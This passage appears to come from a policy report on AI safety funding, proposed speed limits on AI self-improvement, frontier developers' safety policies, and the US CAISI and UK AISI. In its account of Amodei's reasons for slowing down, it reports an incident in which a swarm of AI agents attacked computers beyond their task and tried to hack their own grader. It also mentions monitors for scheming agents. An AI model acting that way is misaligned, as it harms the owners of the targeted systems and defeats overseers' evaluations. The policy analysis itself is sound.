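OpenAI took in another $10 billion that quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Both companies made operating losses, so they couldn't simply have spent this revenue on safety. Anthropic's future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, may be a better guide to the scale of the business. They came to about $895 billion, some 5,600 times Resolution's grant. Public funders can't match that, so the case for public funding depends on finding safety research that doesn't need so much money.

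Much alignment theory needs little more than people, time and a good AI assistant. Examples include Bergemann and Morris's economics, much of Resolution's mathematics, and the work planned by the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit whose founders include cryptographers. The founders want precise definitions of safety, and proofs of what is and isn't achievable, before anyone builds the system.

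Experiments on existing models cost more but are still affordable. An attempt at a hacking task cost AISI about $10 on average with a large token budget, so a grant of £450,000 would pay for tens of thousands of attempts. Researchers can also retrain open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which develops such models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for this kind of work. One project it suggests is testing whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems more than its ability to attack them.

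Outsiders struggle most to find out whether a new training method still works at the largest scale. A method may succeed in a small model and fail in a far more capable one, and only a frontier developer can afford to train the larger model. Outside researchers can therefore produce a promising method, but a developer has to run the final, most expensive experiment. Resolution has ruled out large training runs, and its founders accept that people inside the companies are better placed to tackle some problems.

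### Whether public money adds research

A grant adds less than it seems to if the recipient would have done the work anyway, or if the money mainly raises the pay of people already in the field. Economists call this crowding out, and the best evidence on it comes from other sciences.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that an extra $10 million in medical grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led to between two and three more patents by private companies. The researchers linked grants to later patents through citations. Governments tend to fund promising fields, where companies would have been inventing anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the grants' effect. To avoid this, the researchers used a feature of the NIH's funding rules. Committees organised by scientific topic rank the applications,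 while separate institutes, most of them responsible for particular diseases, decide how far down the ranking they can afford to fund. As a result, some combinations of disease and science get extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

That is encouraging, but medicine differs from AI. A drug company can patent a discovery and sell the medicine, and it must prove the medicine safe before a regulator will approve it, so it has reason to use academic work on safety. A developer that reads a paper on deceptive models may have nothing new to sell and usually needs no regulator's approval. A count of patents also wouldn't show whether AI had become safer.

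In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied defence research because military budgets depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by roughly 5%. The companies also employed more research staff, which suggests that the extra money didn't just go on higher pay.

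Defence ministries often buy the products that result from the research, though, and AISI does not. The study also counts every kind of research. If safety grants encouraged AI companies to spend more on research in general, much of the extra money might go into making models more capable rather than safer.

Goolsbee (1998) was more pessimistic in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so in the short run extra funding increases competition for the same people. Using US survey data on earnings, Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30% to 50% too high. Higher pay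 also raises costs for companies that get no public money, which may lead them to do less research.

AI safety resembles Goolsbee's case in that experienced people are scarce. Resolution's founders say the field lacks people with the experience to start new organisations, and that their own recruitment may make this shortage worse. Several of them came from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and others from Timaeus, an existing safety non-profit. The grant may make these people more productive, but they already worked on AI safety, so counting all 40 to 80 planned posts as new safety researchers would count some people twice.

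The Alignment Project's applications suggest that more funding would produce more safety research. AISI turned down more than 700 of them, including 41 it had shortlisted. Many of the people it did fund are mathematicians, economists and physicists who would probably have worked on something else without a grant, so funding them adds to the supply of safety researchers. The shortage seems to be worst among people who can lead a team. If so, modest grants to newcomers probably add more research per pound than large salaries for established figures, though newcomers also need experienced people to guide them.

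Funders could test for crowding out themselves instead of waiting for economists to do it. UK AISI says that another of its programmes, the Challenge Fund, is for research that would not happen without its grants of £50,000 to £200,000, but applicants have an incentive to claim this whether or not it is true. AISI could instead check how many of the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected for the Alignment Project did the work anyway. The rejected proposals were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be the first direct evidence on crowding out in this field.

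### Relying on the companies' credits and fortunes

Critics can object that much of this outside funding comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project. The AI Biosecurity Lab, the largest item in Britain's October package after AISI, depends on them even more. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises up to £300 million, but only £100 million of that is public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. None of the companies' contribution is cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

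A credit for using a developer's models is worth less to a researcher than the same amount in cash, because the researcher can't use it to pay wages or buy a rival's product. It also costs the developer less than its face value if the developer has spare computing capacity. And a research group that builds its tools around one developer's models will find it awkward to criticise that developer or to switch.

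A fund for independent safety research can come under the industry's control even if an outside organisation runs it at first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropists. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, but in June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The forum has managed the money itself since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund has since awarded more than $5 million to 11 recipients. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The fund therefore supports work that could reflect badly on the companies, but researchers who do such work would have to seek their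 next grant from a fund the industry now controls.

Outside research can also depend on the AI companies through its donors. Resolution starts with a single funder and hopes to add others, and it expects a wave of new philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to Stan's report, that wave depends on two such listings. Safety research would then have the most money when AI companies were worth the most. A fall in their share prices could cut the research budget without making the models any less dangerous. Donors who hold the shares would also lose money if a finding delayed a major release.

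Defenders of mixed funding can reply that the alternative to company credits is often no credits, and that safeguards exist. The Alignment Project keeps its assessment panel separate from the researchers who help applicants, and it has many funders besides the companies. These safeguards protect sensitive projects less well than most others, because each funder may apply its own criteria and the published rules don't explain what happens when a company dislikes a proposal that other funders favour. A government could address this fairly cheaply by reserving its cash for research that companies have a reason to avoid and letting companies provide credits for the rest.

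### Losing the researchers

The companies can also hire people trained with public money. Resolution pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits, but says it won't match the shares that frontier developers offer. Public grants, which average £450,000 for a whole project, are even less likely to match them. If a doctoral student spends three years on a public grant and then joins a developer to work on its next product, taxpayers have paid for part of that company's staff training.

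Supporters answer that published work stays public when its author leaves, and that a developer with more safety-minded staff may behave better. AISI has also recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Irving had worked at both before he joined the government. These points are reasonable, but published papers don't replace the people who supervise students and lead new projects, so a programme that keeps losing its senior people has to keep starting again.

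Britain recently lost researchers to philanthropy when Irving and colleagues from AISI's alignment team left for Resolution, which is building its main office in Berkeley, California, near the companies they might otherwise have joined. This may be good for safety research in general, since they are still doing it and will publish openly by default, but it is a loss for a government that wants its own expertise.

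Training more people would help with both problems, but Resolution doesn't plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for beginners, and they want the field to create more junior posts with room for independent ideas. Universities are better suited to offering such posts than a non-profit trying to finish its work before superintelligence arrives, and they need grants that last longer than the Alignment Project's default of one year.

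## The case that only binding limits can hold back a race

A developer still wins customers by rushing its model out, even if the government tests models well and funds a lot of safety research. In the invented market described earlier, testing and grants did little to reduce the 3 units of sales that a company gained by rushing. Sceptics of non-binding tools therefore want a law that restrains every developer at once, so that none loses business by being careful.

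Many advocates of binding limits value the other tools but find them too weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spent years supporting transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effect on jobs. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Mark Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he called proposals for on-site inspectors "excellent first steps" but said that companies cannot police themselves and need binding oversight.

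Other sceptics think weak measures do harm, because a company with inspectors in the building, or a government with a respected testing institute, can point to them whenever somebody asks for a law. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suspects that inspectors whom a company invites in and can send away serve this purpose. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who thinks such an arrangement "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

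### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company could succeed commercially and draw its rivals into competing on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers also had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work had time to keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable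 swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Similar, milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wanted every developer to act as if the breach had been its own.

Amodei saw little sense in slowing down when campaigners first proposed it in 2023. The models of the time couldn't deceive anyone very well or act on their own, so he thought studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

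His plan has three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first alone. It promised to give embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check its training as well as its finished models. Without such checks, rivals couldn't verify one another's promises to slow down. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need the government's help, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China, and find ways to verify it.

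### The law he proposes and what Anthropic does without it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It appeared on 30 November, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Its five principles, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, are these:

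1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a release, and could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally.
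3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The company's researchers would keep using the older model in the meantime, so each advance would take longer to speed up the next one.

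Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued. He also rejects the idea that lawsuits alone would make companies act safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls liability vital but says it doesn't align incentives by itself.

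Anthropic has started on some of this voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, an experiment it may extend. It has also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

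Anthropic's voluntary wait is a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up in the race, and Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks before. Stanton reports that Amodei says companies can't be left to regulate themselves because a single company that doesn't hold back can endanger the public, however careful the others are.

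Forecasters have estimated how much time the waits would buy. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might automate its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give these median or central estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
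|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The waits add up over several generations of models, but research continues in the meantime with a model that is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that delaying the next training run by six weeks has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. The two sets of figures aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his figures are.

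If the estimates are roughly right, they only partly support the sceptics. Going from the wait that Anthropic accepts on its own to the shortest one it wants in law would delay superintelligence by about 89 more days. But even the legal wait would delay it by only about a third of a year in total, when Amodei hoped for a year or two, so a law that binds every company can still be too weak. Lifland would like a longer wait, and would rather cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research than block models that cross some threshold of capability without matching gains in safety.

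In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Amodei shouldn't need a law, because anyone on course to destroy the world should stop whatever their competitors do. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from losing control, and no progress is made during the waits, waiting 14 days for each generation would give humanity 84 more days. His objection to racing is a moral one, and Amodei's refusal to wait longer unless his rivals show similar restraint is what a game-theoretic model of the race predicts.

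### Safety policies that allow for rivals

The leading developers have written voluntary policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. Changes to these policies show how competition affects a company's promises.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in one of these areas, and during development too for a model with "Critical" capability. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

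OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to changes at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, singled it out at once.

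The conditions would stop OpenAI from quietly copying a reckless competitor. But if a rival has already released a dangerous model, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little to the overall risk, so the third condition is weakest when it matters most. And if every company promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, a single careless release could lower standards everywhere. However, a clause permitting weaker safeguards isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened any.

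Anthropic's change went further. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors didn't keep similar commitments.

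Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do "regardless of what others do" from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the policy's new safety goals are public targets on which the company will grade itself, "rather than being hard commitments". The policy also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

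Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the argument for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that it is "currently not possible" to protect models against a top-priority operation by the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

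GovAI describes Anthropic's main justification for revising its safety policy as a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what every frontier developer does. That is very close to the sceptics' argument, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in being thought careful. The rest of the evidence is more mixed. The new version requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. In May 2025, Anthropic also introduced the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that its policy then required, and found the cost reasonable. It kept that promise, which had sounded expensive, but rewrote later ones before they fell due. Competition would produce that pattern, but so would the discovery that nobody yet knows how to do what the policy required.

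OpenAI has also been revising its framework, as part of what it described as a general tightening of standards. In August 2026 it said that Astra, a model it was then preparing, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause is good evidence against the sceptics' strongest claim, that a company under competitive pressure never slows down without a law. However, it followed a breach that embarrassed the company, and OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume.

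### Who should set the pace

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the AI industry design its own restraints. In his view, Amodei supports rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests it already runs, and would revise his proposals if they hindered the company. Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He would rather see existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

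Karpf makes the same point about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it under threat of heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay evaluators at a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If Anthropic's backers matched that salary, the evaluators would depend on them. If nobody did, the evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

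Some of this criticism fits the November essay less well than the September one. Karpf wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has since said that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic's training runs. Karpf's question about pay remains, because a job at Anthropic can tempt evaluators whether they work under a contract or a law.

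The Future of Life Institute attacks Anthropic's conduct more than its proposals. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (18 November 2026), Tegmark accuses Anthropic of warning the public about human extinction while telling investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. The institute notes that Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that its Claude models write over 90% of its code. It also cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress. It adds that Anthropic broke its promise to pause unsafe development, withheld support for a Californian safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions, and drafted a federal bill that would weaken the states' efforts.

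The institute is campaigning against Anthropic, and Amodei's public position on state laws now differs from the one the institute attributes to the draft. But the two sides want much the same remedy. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, asks Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the company should stop before such a law exists.

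Mowshowitz has a different worry about leading by example. Anthropic tries to stay near the front to pull other companies towards better practices, but this gives them a reason to race. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices on offer are inadequate. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

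### Do soft measures put off rules?

The suspicion that voluntary measures displace laws is harder to test than the claim that they are weak, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without those measures.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's own history. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the company judged binding safety standards premature and favoured transparency, so that evidence could guide later laws. Someone who believes in displacement could argue that this is how three years passed without a federal law on frontier AI. In September 2026 the White House and developers agreed on voluntary commitments, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his own.

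On the other hand, voluntary policies have contributed to binding ones. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like its own within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to create and publish such documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices match Californian and European requirements, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for those practices. These laws mostly require disclosure and leave each company to decide the level of safety it discloses. Voluntary practice may therefore have helped legislators to act while steering them towards rules that developers found easy to accept.

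Britain is a useful test case for displacement because it has an unusually capable testing institute and no dedicated AI law. In September 2026, the month AISI temporarily lost access to new American models, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI's existence may make that delay easier to defend. But a government that hopes to attract AI companies and fears acting alone would have reasons to wait even without a testing institute.

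American politics gives reason for the same caution. Republicans in Congress have followed President Trump in resisting AI regulation, which Anthropic attributes to a preoccupation with competitiveness and growth. They seem unlikely to have passed a strict law even if CAISI had never tested a model.

### What a law can miss

Defenders of the other tools reply that a binding limit may come too late. Stanton reports that Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that a Democratic Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate. If Cohen is right and Congress can't override the veto, a federal limit would have to wait until Trump leaves office in January 2029. The 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives for a far more dangerous swarm end in September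 2027. Companies can change their policies much faster than that. Anthropic issued three further versions of its scaling policy in the three months after February 2026, though a company can loosen a policy as quickly as it can tighten one.

Lawmakers can also write rules that address the wrong problems. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks a law written in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he considered the dangers clear enough to justify mandatory testing, modeled on aircraft safety.

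Anthropic has struggled to tell whether its models cross its own risk thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. If a developer with full access can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, a regulator will struggle to defend a decision to block it. Lifland accepts that such decisions will be contested but thinks government should have the power to make them, because companies can't impartially weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

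A national law also applies only within that country's jurisdiction, so limits on American developers help only until developers elsewhere catch up, unless other countries adopt limits of their own. Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and preventing the theft or copying of models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement, resuming slowly if China refused.

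Each part of Amodei's proposed law also depends on the expertise that non-binding programmes build. The waiting period, for instance, would apply to a model "with significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. A developer eager to use its new model would have an incentive to call the improvement modest and to test it on a small token budget. The agency enforcing the wait would need its own evaluators to notice this, and enough computing power to rerun the tests.

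## Can governments hire technical staff and act on what they learn?

A government needs staff who can test frontier models, and political leaders who listen to them, whether it wants to advise developers or license them. Britain and the United States set up AISI and CAISI, under earlier names, in 2023 to provide this expertise. By the end of November 2026, the British prime minister was quoting AISI in Parliament, while CAISI had no permanent head and had almost stopped publishing.

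### Staff, pay and place in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year (about $88 million), more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, says AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts a temporary loan and the Associated Press doesn't.

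| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | more than 100 technical staff | less than a third of AISI's total |
| Place in government | science and technology ministry | NIST, inside the Commerce Department |
| Leadership in November 2026 | two directors | NIST's director, as acting head |

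Both offices compete for staff with companies that pay far more. According to Karpf, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assumes a typical CAISI salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington in 2025. CAISI would have to pay team leads and senior researchers more, which it can do only through special hiring categories. In Britain, AISI's 2025 job advertisements mostly offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $194,000).

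Some very good people have taken these jobs anyway, including AISI's recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July, CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer reported that many people considered CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Since the two offices face similar limits on pay, the gap in headcount probably has more to do with their budgets.

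Governments also have to keep the technical staff they hire. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit experts for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A researcher gives up less money by staying for two years than by making a career in government. But an office that relies on short stays has to keep replacing its staff, and evaluators who expect to return to industry have a reason not to offend the companies they test. AISI also has a turnover problem, having just lost several of its alignment researchers to Resolution.

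### CAISI's budget and what more money would buy

In the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. That came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to a letter to Congress that ARI (2026) organised. A $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, covering fiscal years 2025 and 2026, added about $5 million in 2026 and brought that year's total to about $15 million. In November the Associated Press again gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year. Unless something has replaced the loan, CAISI began the new fiscal year with about a third less money.

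Several proposals would give it more:

| Yearly amount | Who proposed it | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | a House bill, for 2027 to 2032 | the present work, with a little more of it |
| $26 million | IFP, for a "limited" CAISI | core tests of new American and foreign models, basic standards, twice-yearly meetings with industry |
| $27 million | the president's budget request for 2027 | $11 million for existing work; $16 million for faster testing, checks on Chinese models and tracking AI progress |
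| $84 million | IFP, for an "equipped" CAISI | every task the administration has given CAISI, including work with intelligence agencies and a larger role in international standards |
| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte | a longer list of duties, which in one draft bill includes licensing private auditors of AI models |

Obernolte, a California Republican, also sponsored the $20 million bill, which a House committee approved unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He called the sum "insufficient" and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI may hire, then withdrew both. He admitted that nobody could yet know the right amount. According to Transformer, a House rule limits what a new bill may authorise, and the limit for CAISI was $20 million,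 less than the president had requested. Even that isn't guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money separately.

IFP's estimate is easier to examine because it is itemized. It allocates $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running the tests and following the field, $10.2 million to sharing results with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing frontier researchers into government. These four items total $52 million, enough for roughly 150 people at IFP's full cost of about $350,000 each. The other $32 million covers managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

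IFP's formula leaves about $6 million for computing. At early 2026 prices, that would pay for about 1,250 runs through AISI's large set of hacking tasks, at about $4,800 per model. It would pay for fewer if the number of tokens needed for each attempt kept growing several-fold a year.

A larger budget would let CAISI test more models more thoroughly, but officials could still ignore the results, as they appear to have done in the biggest decisions of 2026.

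### How CAISI lost influence in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to the company. Any government that recruits from industry may face this problem, because only a few companies build frontier models and the people who know most about them have usually worked for one. Burns was replaced by Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office in President Trump's first term. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

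On 2 June an executive order put other agencies in charge of measuring how well advanced models can hack. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to build a classified testing process and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Within days, the press reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its own evaluations.

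That month the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

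Bessent and Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The ban ended later in June, once Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan, according to Zhang Yaqi on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. CAISI also had only a small part in the administration's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

These accounts rely on what insiders told reporters about private discussions. A technical briefing may have changed somebody's mind without anyone mentioning it, and the decisions may have been sensible even if politics drove them. Still, reporters credited other offices, not CAISI, with influencing some of the government's most forceful action yet against an AI model. Commerce had binding power in June, but the law that allowed it to block the models didn't require it to consult the government's own testers.

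### The case for secrecy and Senator Budd's reply

The Wall Street Journal linked the White House's move against CAISI to growing national security concerns. There is a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers and show a foreign government which model is worth stealing. The NSA also has hacking experience and intelligence about foreign hackers that a measurement agency can't match.

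Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it, but he asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers and developers build on the results. CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

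Budd's compromise looks workable, since AISI already publishes general trends while withholding dangerous details. Secrecy also creates a problem he didn't mention. If the government blocks one company's model and approves another's based on classified scores, outsiders can't check whether the scores justified the difference. This matters more when the administration is openly quarreling with one of the companies.

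### CAISI since July

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The same month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws. Zhang, citing CNBC, notes that the official list of participants included many federal agencies but not CAISI.

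CAISI did publish its findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 that month, so the order to stop publishing either had exceptions or didn't cover Chinese models. In August members of Congress began asking why the other reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Authority over AI moved closer to the president in the autumn. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor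 coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think the change could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports the second view, because AISI has benefited from links to the prime minister's office, such as Jade Leung's role as AI adviser. But AISI can publish, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice when ministers ignore it. CAISI has lost most of its ability to speak publicly, so it would gain access to the White House without the same safeguard.

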